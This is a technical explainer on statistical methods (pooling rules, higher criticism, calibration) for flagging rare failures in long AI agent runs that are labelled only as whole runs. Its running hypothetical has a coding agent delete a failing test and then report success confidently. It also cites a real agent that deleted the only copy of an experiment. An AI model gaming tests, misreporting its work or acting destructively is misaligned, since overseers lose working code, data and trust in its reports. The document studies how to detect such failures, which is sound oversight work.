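# Detecting rare failures in long AI trajectories when only the whole trajectory is labelled

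## Long trajectories, whole-trajectory labels and pooling rules

A trajectory is the full record of one run of an AI model. It can contain the text the model wrote, the actions it took and the observations it received, or the internal activations behind them. Detecting failures in long trajectories means deciding whether a run went wrong when only a few of its hundreds or thousands of steps show it. The people who build such detectors usually know which runs failed but rarely know which steps show the failure.

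In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands) spends 400 steps on a bug report. At step 212 it cannot get one test to pass, so it deletes the test. It then tidies up and ends with a confident summary. An evaluator runs the original test suite, which the patch fails, and labels the whole run "failed", without identifying step 212. Four hundred steps is fairly long. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which software-engineering tasks took 28 steps on average and the longest runs reached 200.

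### Why the labels are coarse

A script can check an outcome by running the tests or comparing the final answer with a key, but labelling a step requires a person to read the log and follow the reasoning. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked three experts to mark the decisive error in 184 failure logs from systems of several cooperating language models. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes of expert time per log, and each was unsure about 15 to 30% of the annotations. The team left out further runs of one system because its logs were too long to annotate.

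Some of that uncertainty comes from the definition of "decisive", and more careful reading won't remove it. Suppose that in the invented run the agent had already rewritten the wrong function at step 180, and that a reviewing component approved the changes at step 390. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction, with everything after it done properly, would have turned failure into success, which here is step 180. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame the step where the last chance of recovery was missed. Here that is step 390, where the reviewer should have caught the problem. Rahman and colleagues look for the first step that was wrong on the evidence available at the time. If the agent could not have known at step 180 that it had the wrong function, they would probably choose step 212.

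Even annotators who share a definition disagree. On 220 failed runs, Chen and colleagues measured first-round agreement of 0.64 on the decisive step and 0.72 on the responsible component (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Rahman and colleagues reported somewhat higher agreement, 0.73 on which step held the first mistake and 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake, though they used a different statistic, Cohen's kappa. Model judges also disagree. For *ReCast* (2026), three large language models each named the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, about half, and 384 runs needed manual review.

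Most developers have only whole-trajectory labels, which carry little information. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) complain in *What Resolve Rate Hides* that a single pass or fail doesn't explain why a coding run failed. It can also be the wrong label for a safety monitor. If an agent deletes a failing test and the evaluator runs the test suite as the agent left it, the run might well be labelled "passed". Rahman and colleagues document real runs that were scored as successes despite harmful actions. In one, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

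### Bags, fragments and the standard assumption

Multiple-instance learning, the branch of machine learning that works from labels on sets of items, has suitable terms for this problem. Dietterich and colleagues introduced it in 1997 for drug molecules, which can take many shapes and count as active if at least one shape binds to the target. In recounting this example, *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) explains that an experiment shows that a molecule binds but not which shape binds.

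Here the set, or *bag*, is one trajectory $X = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Each $x_i$ is a *fragment* (an "instance" in that literature), which may be a token, a step or a short window. The bag has a known label $Y$, equal to 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not. Each fragment has a label $y_i$ of its own, which nobody has recorded. The *standard multiple-instance assumption* ties them together:

$$Y = \max_i \, y_i .$$

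The natural starting point is to assume that a run has failed if and only if at least one fragment is bad. This is a strong assumption for agents, because many of them make mistakes and recover. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports at least one error in 71% of successful coding runs. Some failures also exist only in a combination of steps that look harmless individually.

A detector has three parts. A *fragment scorer* $f$ turns each fragment into a number $s_i = f(x_i)$, higher for stronger signs of failure. A *pooling rule* $P$ turns the $n$ numbers into one. A threshold $\tau$ turns that one number into a verdict, so that the detector flags the run when

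$$P(s_1, \dots, s_n) \ge \tau .$$

How the scorer comes to exist, when the only labels are on whole runs, is a separate difficulty.

The *witness rate* is the share of fragments in a failed trajectory that show the failure, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$. In the invented run, if only the deletion counts, it is 1 in 400 steps, or 0.25%. The rate depends on what counts as a fragment. Splitting the same run into 20 windows of 20 steps gives a witness rate of 5%, while splitting it into tokens, say a million with 20 in the deletion command, gives 0.002%. A pooling rule that works well at 5% may fail at 0.002%.

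### The pooling rules

Let a short run have six fragments with the scores

$$0.1,\quad 0.3,\quad 0.1,\quad 0.9,\quad 0.2,\quad 0.2$$

where the fourth fragment is the deleted test, and let the threshold be 0.5. Most of the formulas below appear side by side in McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, who use them for probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of a larger model. The top-k mean is a simple form of an idea in the survey by Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), *Multiple Instance Learning*: rank the fragments and average those at the top. In the table, $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the scores in descending order. The weights $a_i$ are positive and sum to 1.

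| Rule | Formula | Setting | Result | Flag at 0.5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ | none | 0.30 | no |
| Maximum | $\max_i s_i$ | none | 0.90 | yes |
| Top-k mean | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{(j)}$ | $k=2$ | 0.60 | yes |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=0}^{m-1} s_{i+t}$ | $m=3$ | 0.43 | no |
| Softmax weighting by score | $\sum_i a_i s_i$, with $a_i = e^{s_i/\phi} / \sum_j e^{s_j/\phi}$ | $\phi=0.2$ | 0.81 | yes |
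| Softmax weighting by score | same | $\phi=1$ | 0.39 | no |
| Attention pooling | $\sum_i a_i s_i$, with $a_i = e^{q_i} / \sum_j e^{q_j}$ | weight 0.7 on fragment 4, 0.06 on each other | 0.68 | yes |
| Attention pooling | same | weight 0.5 on fragment 2, 0.1 on each other | 0.30 | no |

In attention pooling, a second learned function produces $q_i = g(x_i)$, so a fragment's weight does not have to increase with its score. The weights in the table are two examples of what training might produce.

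Several of these rules have a parameter that moves them between the maximum and the mean. The top-k mean is the maximum at $k=1$ and the mean at $k=n$, and the window length $m$ does the same for rolling means. Softmax weighting approaches the maximum as the temperature $\phi$ goes to 0 and the mean as $\phi$ grows. Attention, by contrast, can fall below the mean, because it can put its weight on low-scoring fragments. Rolling means are the only rule here that depends on the order of the scores. Moving the 0.3 next to the 0.9 raises the rolling-mean result from 0.43 to 0.47 but doesn't change the mean, the maximum, the top-k mean or softmax weighting.

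Using the same threshold for every rule is a little unfair to the mean, since anyone using the mean would tune a lower one. Lowering the threshold works with six fragments, but mostly fails with 400 because of *dilution*: one high score has less effect on the mean as fragments are added. If the other 399 fragments average 0.18, as the five harmless ones do here, the failed run has a mean of 0.182, compared with 0.180 for a clean run with the same background. Ordinary variation between runs will easily exceed that 0.002 gap. The maximum is still 0.9 at any length, but each added fragment is another chance for a harmless step to score high, so longer runs produce more false alarms.

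The mean can still work well on other tasks. McKenzie and colleagues compared most of these rules for detecting high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. The mean, softmax weighting and attention did best, with only small gaps between them. They think this is probably because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on context spread over all of it. The evidence of a deleted test, by contrast, is concentrated in a small part of the trajectory.

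### Pooling scores and pooling features

All the rules above score each fragment and then combine the scores. One can also do it the other way round: describe each fragment by a feature vector $h_i$, combine the vectors into a single vector $z$, and score once, with a classifier applied to $z$. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, call these the instance-level and the embedding-level approach. Their own method pools features with learned weights:

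$$z = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\right)},$$

where training sets the vector $w$ and the matrix $V$. A "gated" version multiplies the tanh term, element by element, by a second learned term between 0 and 1, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero and may be too simple to express the weights one wants.

For a linear classifier and a weighted average the distinction is empty. With classifier weights $\theta$,

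$$\theta^\top \sum_i a_i h_i = \sum_i a_i \, \theta^\top h_i ,$$

so as long as the weights are the same, scoring first or last gives the same number. The two approaches come apart once the classifier after pooling is nonlinear. Suppose one feature marks "read a password file" and another marks "sent data to an outside server", and the two happen 150 steps apart. Taking the maximum of each feature separately gives a pooled vector with both marks set, and a classifier can then insist on both. A scorer that takes each step alone never sees the pair.

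The drawback of feature pooling is that it yields no fragment scores. Ilse and colleagues propose the attention weights as a proxy, reasoning that in a positive bag the fragments responsible should get high weights. Training may produce this pattern, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. A weight measures how much a fragment counted towards the prediction, and a fragment can count heavily because it is evidence that nothing went wrong.

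### Flagging, alarms and localisation

"Detecting the failure" can mean three jobs. *Flagging* takes a finished trajectory and returns a verdict. An *alarm* has to go off during the run, using only the fragments $x_1, \dots, x_t$ seen so far. *Localisation* identifies the fragments that show the failure. For the coding agent, an alarm at step 213 leaves 187 steps in which somebody could stop the run. A correct flag after step 400 is useful for statistics and for refusing the patch, but it comes long after the test was removed.

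A rule that flags finished runs well is not necessarily a good alarm when applied at every step. The running mean of the six scores goes 0.10, 0.20, 0.17, 0.35, 0.32, 0.30. With a threshold of 0.33, it raises an alarm at the fourth fragment, but the finished run scores 0.30 and is not flagged. The running maximum never falls, so it raises an alarm during a run if and only if the finished run is flagged. The other rules need a separate alarm threshold, calibrated on the highest value the running score reaches in each clean run.

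With whole-trajectory labels, an evaluator can test flagging directly by running the detector on labelled trajectories it was not trained on and counting how many failed runs and how many clean runs it flags. The clean-run count gives the *trajectory false-alarm rate*. The same labels only partly test alarms. They show whether an alarm went off in failed runs and stayed off in clean ones, but not whether it went off at the right time. In a failed run, an alarm at step 20, before anything was wrong, and one at step 399 both count as successes.

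*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) treats each prefix of a mathematical argument (the question plus the first $t$ steps) as a fragment and calls a prefix bad once it contains an error. The first bad prefix therefore marks the earliest mistake, which is close to what an alarm needs. But the last prefix contains the whole argument, so it alone determines the label. A model trained with the maximum as the pooling rule soon gave meaningful scores only to the final prefix and a trivial value to every earlier one. Such a model may flag bad arguments well once they are finished but be useless for alarms and for localisation.

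Whole-trajectory labels can't test whether a detector locates the failure. If the scorer ignores the deletion at step 212 and instead fires on the cheerful summary at step 400, the detector still gets full marks, because its verdict and the label are both "failed". Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, point out that the consequences of an error, such as repeated error messages and failed retries, can look more anomalous than the error itself, so the highest-scoring step may come well after the source. Conversely, a scorer can be accurate on most fragments and still give wrong verdicts on whole bags. In an example from Carbonneau and colleagues, a scorer misjudges 1% of the fragments in every clean bag, so taking the maximum fragment score misclassifies every one of those bags even though the scorer is right on 99% of their fragments.

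To measure localisation, somebody has to mark fragments in at least a small test set. In *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) trained sound detectors on about 50,000 ten-second recordings labelled only as whole clips, then tested them on 488 recordings with marked start and end times for each sound. The pooling rule made little difference to how well the detectors named the sounds in a clip. F1, a score that balances missed events against false ones, was between 45.3 and 50.0% for all five rules, and the mean scored highest. The mean was the worst at timing, with an error rate of 105.9%, so it made more mistakes than there were one-second segments containing an event. The best rule for timing, with an error rate of 84.3%, weights each moment by its own score (it would give 0.56 on the six scores above). A vehicle or a siren can fill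 much of a ten-second clip, so witness rates in these recordings are probably far higher than one step in 400, and the ranking of the rules may not carry over to agents.

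## How weak a signal can be when fragments are already scored

How well a pooling rule can detect failures depends on how many fragments show the failure and how far their scores stand out. To study this separately from the quality of the scorer, suppose the scorer is finished and its behaviour is completely known. Each benign fragment's score is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). In a failed trajectory, a few fragments instead have scores drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu > 0$ and the same standard deviation. The detector receives all $n$ scores without knowing which fragments these are. Since nothing has to be learned, every missed failure arises from combining the scores.

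### The mean and the maximum on the same trajectories

Suppose a trajectory has 1,000 fragments, five of which show the failure with $\mu = 4$, and the detector flags 1% of clean trajectories.

If each trajectory is judged by its maximum score, a clean trajectory stays unflagged only if all 1,000 scores are below the threshold $\tau$. Let $\Phi(\tau)$ be the probability that one benign score is below $\tau$. Leaving 99% of clean trajectories unflagged then requires $\Phi(\tau)^{1000} = 0.99$, so each benign score can exceed $\tau$ with a probability of only about 1 in 100,000, which gives $\tau = 4.26$. A failure fragment scores 4 higher on average than a benign one, so it exceeds $\tau$ if its score is more than 0.26 above its own average, which happens with probability 0.396. All five failure fragments stay below $\tau$ with probability $0.604^5 = 0.080$. The failure is missed only if the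 benign fragments also stay below $\tau$, which has probability 0.99, so the maximum misses about 8% of these failures and catches 92%.

For the mean, we can use the sum of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which is standard normal in a clean trajectory and has a 1% threshold of 2.33. The five fragments add $5 \times 4 / \sqrt{1000} = 0.63$. To reach the threshold, the noise must add at least the remaining 1.69, which happens 4.5% of the time.

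If the same five failure fragments are in a trajectory of 100,000 fragments, the maximum needs a threshold of 5.20. Each failure fragment passes it with probability 0.115, and at least one score passes in 46% of such trajectories. The mean's shift drops to $20/\sqrt{100{,}000} = 0.063$, so the mean catches 1.2% of them, hardly more than the 1% of clean trajectories it flags by accident.

The ranking reverses when the evidence is faint and widespread. If 300 of 1,000 scores rise by 0.5, the mean shifts by $150/\sqrt{1000} = 4.74$ of its standard deviations, twice its threshold, and catches 99% of such trajectories. For a single raised fragment to pass the maximum's threshold of 4.26, noise would have to add 3.76, which has a chance of about 1 in 12,000. Even with 300 raised fragments, the maximum therefore catches only 3%. McKenzie and colleagues suspected that something like this explained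 the mean's good results on high-stakes conversations.

| Raised fragments | Maximum: threshold | Maximum: caught | Mean: shift (threshold 2.33) | Mean: caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 1,000, by 4 | 4.26 | 92% | 0.63 | 4.5% |
| 5 of 100,000, by 4 | 5.20 | 46% | 0.063 | 1.2% |
| 300 of 1,000, by 0.5 | 4.26 | 3% | 4.74 | 99% |

The maximum's threshold has to rise with length. If a developer tuned it to 4.26 on trajectories of 1,000 fragments, the detector would flag $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of clean trajectories of 100,000 fragments. (The case of million-token prompts covers measured false-alarm rates on long prompts.) The threshold can rise slowly, because the highest of $n$ benign scores grows roughly like $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, with natural logarithms, which is 3.7 for 1,000 fragments and 4.8 for 100,000. When length increases a hundredfold, the maximum needs about one more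 unit of signal strength, whereas the mean's shift is divided by ten. The same logarithmic growth appears for a classifier that has to learn its attention weights.

### The detection boundary

The maximum beats the mean on rare, strong signals, but perhaps a cleverer rule beats both. Statisticians have worked out exactly how faint a signal can be before every rule fails. Their approach lets $n$ grow and makes the signal rarer at the same time. The share of raised fragments is $\varepsilon = n^{-\beta}$, so there are about $n^{1-\beta}$ of them, and their mean is

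$$\mu = \sqrt{2 r \log n}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means a rarer signal. The strength $r$ compares $\mu$ with the highest benign score, and at $r = 1$ the two are about level. As Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, recounts, Yuri Ingster and Jiashun Jin independently found a sharp transition in this problem. In the notation of Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, it lies at

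$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34, \\ \left(1 - \sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

If $r$ is above $\rho^*(\beta)$, some test has false-alarm and miss rates that both go to zero as $n$ grows. If $r$ is below it, the two error rates of any test add up to 1 in the limit, so no test does better than flagging trajectories at random.

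One can see where the formula comes from by counting the scores above a cutoff $\sqrt{2q \log n}$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a clean trajectory has about $n^{1-q}$ such scores, give or take $n^{(1-q)/2}$. For a cutoff above $\mu$, the raised fragments add about $n^{1-\beta-(\sqrt q - \sqrt r)^2}$. Dividing the addition by the random variation gives $n$ to the power

$$\frac{1+q}{2} - \beta - (\sqrt q - \sqrt r)^2 ,$$

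and the signal becomes visible if some choice of $q$ makes this exponent positive. For $r$ below 1/4 the best choice is $q = 4r$, which gives an exponent of $r - (\beta - \frac12)$. For larger $r$ the best choice is $q = 1$, because benign scores almost never go higher, and the exponent is $(1-\beta) - (1-\sqrt r)^2$. Setting each exponent to zero gives one branch of the boundary.

Using the maximum amounts to always fixing $q = 1$, so its detection boundary is $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$ for every $\beta$ in this range. This matches the optimum for $\beta \ge 3/4$ and lies above it for smaller $\beta$. The mean fails for all $\beta > 1/2$ because its shift shrinks like $n^{1/2-\beta}$. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) reports the same division in linear regression. There, a sum-type test is essentially optimal for $\beta$ up to 1/2 and a maximum-type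 test is optimal from 3/4, while both are suboptimal, and sometimes powerless, in between.

For a trajectory of 10,000 fragments, $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ is 4.29, and the first two columns below show the boundary converted to means. The last two columns, from the exact calculation used earlier, show the mean each rule needs to catch 90% of failures with 1% false alarms.

| Raised fragments | $\beta$ | Boundary, best possible rule | Boundary, maximum | Maximum, 90% caught | Mean, 90% caught |
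| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 361 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 36 |
| 32 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 11 |

The boundary is asymptotic, and using it as a specification at this length is far too optimistic. With ten fragments raised by 2.1, which is at the boundary, the maximum catches only about 5% of failures. Donoho and Jin warn that the sample sizes needed close to the boundary can be enormous. In one of their examples, with $\beta = 1/2$ and $r = 0.05$, the signal is detectable in theory, but even with ten billion observations its expected excess (2.3 standard deviations) is below the level that clean data typically reach (2.5). The maximum also does better against the mean in the exact calculation than the theory suggests. At 10,000 fragments, the mean outperforms the maximum only once about 140 fragments, or 1.4% of the trajectory, are raised.

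### Higher criticism

A test that compares the likelihood of the scores with and without a signal reaches the boundary, but it requires the values of $\beta$ and $r$ in advance, which nobody knows for an agent's next failure. Higher criticism is a statistic that doesn't require them.

John Tukey told a story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. He proposed testing the number of significant results itself, by calculating how many standard deviations it lies above the expected number. Here the result is −0.43, so the 11 significant tests are no evidence of a real effect. Donoho and Jin extended this method from the 5% level to all significance levels at once.

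1. Convert each score $x_i$ into a p-value, $p_i = 1 - \Phi(x_i)$, the probability that a benign fragment scores at least as high. A score of 4.26 becomes 0.00001.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(n)}$.
3. At each rank $i$, compare the $i$ fragments that have p-values up to $p_{(i)}$ with the $n p_{(i)}$ that a clean trajectory would have on average, and divide the excess by its standard deviation:

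$$\mathrm{HC}_i = \frac{i - n p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{n p_{(i)} (1 - p_{(i)})}} .$$

4. Take the largest $\mathrm{HC}_i$ over the smaller half of the p-values and flag the trajectory if it exceeds a critical value.

Donoho and Jin simulated a case with a million scores, 1,000 of them raised by 2.04. At a 1% false alarm rate, testing the mean score would catch 39% of such trajectories, and testing the maximum would catch 17%. Counting the scores above various cutoffs gives the following expected values.

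| Cutoff | Benign scores above it | Standard deviation | Added by the signal | Excess in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500,000 | 500 | 479 | 1.0 |
| 2.04 | 20,700 | 142 | 479 | 3.4 |
| 3.5 | 233 | 15 | 72 | 4.7 |
| 4.08 | 23 | 4.7 | 21 | 4.4 |

Most of the raised scores are around 2.04, but so many benign scores are there too that a higher cutoff works better. Both kinds become rarer at higher scores, and benign ones do so faster. In the limit of very long trajectories, the best cutoff for a weak signal is $2\mu$, though at a million fragments it is still nearer 3.5. The best cutoff would be different for a rarer or stronger signal, but higher criticism tries them all, so nobody has to know the best one in advance. Donoho and Jin prove that it detects every signal above the boundary as $n$ grows. They also show that two familiar alternatives do worse. Fisher's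 method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, fails for every $\beta$ above 1/2, and the usual procedure for controlling the false discovery rate (the expected share of false findings among all findings) does no better than using the largest score alone.

Because higher criticism tries every cutoff, it needs a larger critical value than a test based on the mean, which needs 2.33 standard deviations for a 1% false-alarm rate. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated critical values of 3.95 for 1,000 scores and 3.99 for 125,000, using a trimmed version that skips p-values below $1/n$. The untrimmed version has a critical value of about 10 at either length, because a single very small p-value can make $\mathrm{HC}_1$ huge. In the million-score case, the standardized count of scores above 3.5 would by itself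 exceed a critical value of 4 in roughly three out of four failed trajectories, a much higher detection rate than the maximum or the mean would give.

Which version is better depends on the failure. With five fragments at 4 among 1,000, the strictest threshold the trimmed version can use is the score that 1 in 1,000 ordinary fragments exceed. About 5 fragments exceed it, where 1 is expected by chance. That excess of 4 standard deviations is about equal to the critical value, so the trimmed version has roughly an even chance of detecting the failure, compared with 92% for the maximum. The untrimmed version does about as well as the maximum here, since a single score of 4.27 pushes it over its critical value of 10. Higher criticism is best suited to failures that leave weak evidence in dozens of fragments. When one or two fragments carry all the evidence, as with a deleted test or a leaked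 password, the maximum is simpler and loses little.

It also does little to locate those traces. In the million-score case, the verdict on the trajectory is right, but about 305 fragments score above 3.5, and 233 of them are benign.

### A test on language-model tokens

The application closest to language models is watermark detection. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model leaves in its text by using a secret key to help choose each token. When people edit the text, the changed tokens lose the pattern, leaving a mixture of signal and noise. In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) tested an existing detection rule on texts of 400 tokens at a 1% false-alarm rate. The rule caught 87.8% of unedited texts, 64.7% after synonyms replaced 5% of the tokens, and 30.2% when the edits hit the 5% with the strongest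 signal.

Li and colleagues also derived a boundary for when a watermark can be detected in edited text. If a share $n^{-p}$ of the $n$ tokens still carries the watermark and the signal per token weakens like $n^{-q}$, detection is possible when $q + 2p < 1$. Rules that add up token scores work only when $q + p < 1/2$. A test related to higher criticism, which compares the whole distribution of p-values with the one expected for human text, works across the full range where detection is possible. In their experiments, its advantage was clearest when the edits targeted the tokens with the strongest signal.

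Detecting watermarks has one big advantage over detecting agent failures, which is that anyone with the key knows exactly how the scores of unwatermarked text are distributed. A developer with a failure scorer has to estimate the benign distribution, which may also change from one trajectory to the next.

### Correlated and shifting scores

Scores of neighbouring fragments are seldom independent. A probe that reads token 501 works from activations that depend on the 500 tokens before it, and a run on a frightening topic may score slightly higher throughout. If every pair of fragments in a 1,000-fragment trajectory has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the sum more than triples, and the mean's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 24%. Raising the mean's threshold to restore the 1% rate cuts detection of the 300 faint fragments from 99% to about 19%. The maximum's false-alarm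 rate still can't exceed about 1%. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of benign scores above its threshold of 4.26, which is 0.01, and the chance of at least one such score can't be higher than that number.

*Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (Hall and Jin, 2008) found that short-range correlation between scores has no first-order effect on higher criticism. Under long-range correlation, the statistic behaves as if the data consisted of large blocks with one usable score each. If scores barely change over stretches of 100 fragments, a trajectory of 10,000 fragments is equivalent to about 100 independent scores. The maximum score can do better than higher criticism in such cases.

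Correlation in the noise can also help detection if its structure is known. In the extreme case, the noise is the same at every fragment and can be subtracted. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, show that independent noise is the hardest case for a method that exploits the correlation. Their method first transforms the scores to make the noise independent, which makes the signal stand out more, and then applies higher criticism. It needs the correlations or a good estimate of them, and an estimate from coding runs may not fit a run of web browsing.

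Shifts in benign scores between tasks are probably the more serious problem. If thresholds on the mean and maximum scores are each set to flag 1% of clean trajectories of 1,000 fragments, a small shift can raise either rate sharply. When benign scores on a new task average 0.1 instead of 0, the threshold on the mean flags 80% of clean trajectories and the threshold on the maximum flags 1.6%. When their standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1, the rates are 2.6% for the mean and 17% for the maximum. Both changes are small enough to miss in a histogram.

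Geneticists had the same problem when they tested thousands of genes at once. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) describes how correlation alone can shift and widen the distribution of null scores, which makes it disastrous to assume a standard normal. Bradley Efron's remedy is an *empirical null*, which estimates the centre and width of the benign scores from the data. For a set of HIV data, *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) gives a centre of −0.011 and a standard deviation of 0.75, compared with 0 and 1 for a standard normal.

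A developer can standardise the scores within each trajectory by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This suits the maximum and higher criticism, since a handful of raised fragments hardly affects the average or the standard deviation. It makes the mean useless, because every trajectory then has a mean of zero, and a failure that raises a third of the fragments looks like a new baseline. The p-values also remain inexact. Donoho and Jin standardised the scores of 3,571 genes in a leukaemia study this way and obtained a p-value for the whole collection of about 0.00005 when they assumed normal scores, but about 0.01 when they shuffled the real data instead.

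Fragments also differ in how much evidence they give a scorer; a 2,000-word step, for example, gives more than a two-word command. *Thresholding the higher criticism test statistic for optimality in a heterogeneous setting* (Chan, 2023) proves that plain higher criticism is no longer optimal in comparable problems. Restricting it to units with enough data, and trying several thresholds for how much is enough, makes it optimal again.

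### Calibrating the tail

The threshold of 4.26 came from a formula for the normal distribution. Real scores have no such formula, and the threshold has to sit where a benign fragment lands once in 100,000 times. The standard substitute for a formula is an empirical p-value. With $m$ benign fragments set aside for calibration, a new score $x$ gets

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration scores} \ge x\}}{m + 1} .$$

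*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies these p-values, which cannot fall below $1/(m+1)$ when there are $m$ calibration fragments. With 10,000 calibration fragments, even the most extreme score cannot reach the 1-in-100,000 level. Trajectories of 1,000 fragments require about 100,000 benign calibration fragments, and trajectories of 100,000 require about ten million. The calibration fragments should also come from many runs, since fragments of the same run resemble each other.

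Rules that combine many p-values can also raise too many false alarms, because all the fragments share one calibration set. If its scores happen to be low, every new fragment looks slightly too suspicious. Bates and colleagues calculate that Fisher's method, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, raises false alarms 20.5% of the time when there are three new fragments for each calibration fragment. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) gives the corrected threshold, which in this case is twice as far above the statistic's expected value.

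One could also set the threshold by fitting a curve to the highest benign scores and extrapolating. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates with extreme-value distributions to predict, from a limited set of test queries, how often a model will misbehave in large-scale use. Its forecasts assume that the test queries resemble later ones and that the sample already reaches the extreme tail. An extrapolated threshold for fragment scores would depend on the same assumptions.

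It is often easier to calibrate on whole trajectories. The developer computes the pooled score, such as the maximum, for each of several hundred benign trajectories and sets the threshold near the top of those values. Correlation within a trajectory is then not a problem, provided that new trajectories resemble the old ones in length and kind. Conformal thresholds, which robot monitors use, are a careful version of this method. The drawback is that each trajectory counts as only one observation. Suppose a detector raises no alarm on 300 fresh benign trajectories. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have a $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, chance of doing the same, so the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trajectories without an alarm.

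### Base rates

A false-alarm rate of 1% may still be far too high. Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 fails, and the detector is the maximum from the first example, which catches 92% of failures. Among 100,000 trajectories, 100 fail, and the detector flags 92 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 clean ones, or 999. Only 92 of its 1,091 alarms, about 8%, are correct.

For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07%. This would require raising the threshold from 4.26 to 4.83, which would reduce the share of failures caught from 92% to 68%. To confirm such a low rate, the developer would need about 4,400 benign trajectories with no alarms.

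## What can be learned from whole-trajectory labels alone

The calculations so far assumed a fragment scorer that was already trained. A developer who has labels only for whole trajectories must train the scorer from those labels. The most obvious method, which some robot monitors use, is to copy each trajectory's label to all of its fragments and train an ordinary classifier on the labelled fragments.

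### Copying the label to every fragment

If trajectories again have 1,000 fragments and each failed one contains five failure fragments (a witness rate of 0.5%), copying the label "failure" to every fragment of a failed trajectory mislabels 995 of them. Under the standard assumption, every label copied from a clean trajectory is correct, so the only errors are benign fragments labelled "failure".

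This is less hopeless than it sounds. Suppose the training set has equally many failed and clean trajectories, and benign fragments look the same in both. An ordinary benign fragment then has the copied label "failure" 49.9% of the time. If a certain kind of fragment is $\lambda$ times as common among failure fragments as among benign ones, the figure is

$$\frac{0.995 + 0.005\lambda}{1.995 + 0.005\lambda},$$

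which is 51.1% for $\lambda = 10$ and 85.7% for $\lambda = 1{,}000$. Because it always rises with $\lambda$, a classifier that estimated it perfectly would rank the fragments in the right order, despite having learned from labels that were nearly all wrong on the failed side.

But estimating such small differences takes a lot of data. Suppose each fragment is a vector of 4,096 activations (a common size in language models), each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and a failure shifts the vector by 4 in one unknown direction. The simplest way to find that direction is to subtract the average fragment labelled "clean" from the average fragment labelled "failure". With copied labels, the true difference between those averages is only 0.02, and getting within 45 degrees of the right direction takes about 20,000 failed trajectories and as many clean ones. If somebody had marked the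 five failure fragments in each failed trajectory, about 50 of each would be enough.

### When the errors are random

Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, showed that learning from bags can be reduced to learning from single examples with one-sided label noise. Their reduction assumes that every fragment in every bag is an independent draw from the same distribution. The learner can then take one fragment from each bag and give it the bag's label. If a random fragment is bad with probability $p$, there are two cases:

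- A bad fragment always gets the right label, because its presence makes the bag positive.
- A benign fragment gets the wrong label if any of the other $n-1$ fragments is bad, which has probability $1-(1-p)^{n-1}$.

This probability is the same for every benign fragment, whatever it contains, so the errors are random, and many algorithms tolerate errors of this kind. According to Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012), every problem known to be efficiently learnable from correct labels is also known to be efficiently learnable with this one-sided noise, although nobody has proved that this must always hold.

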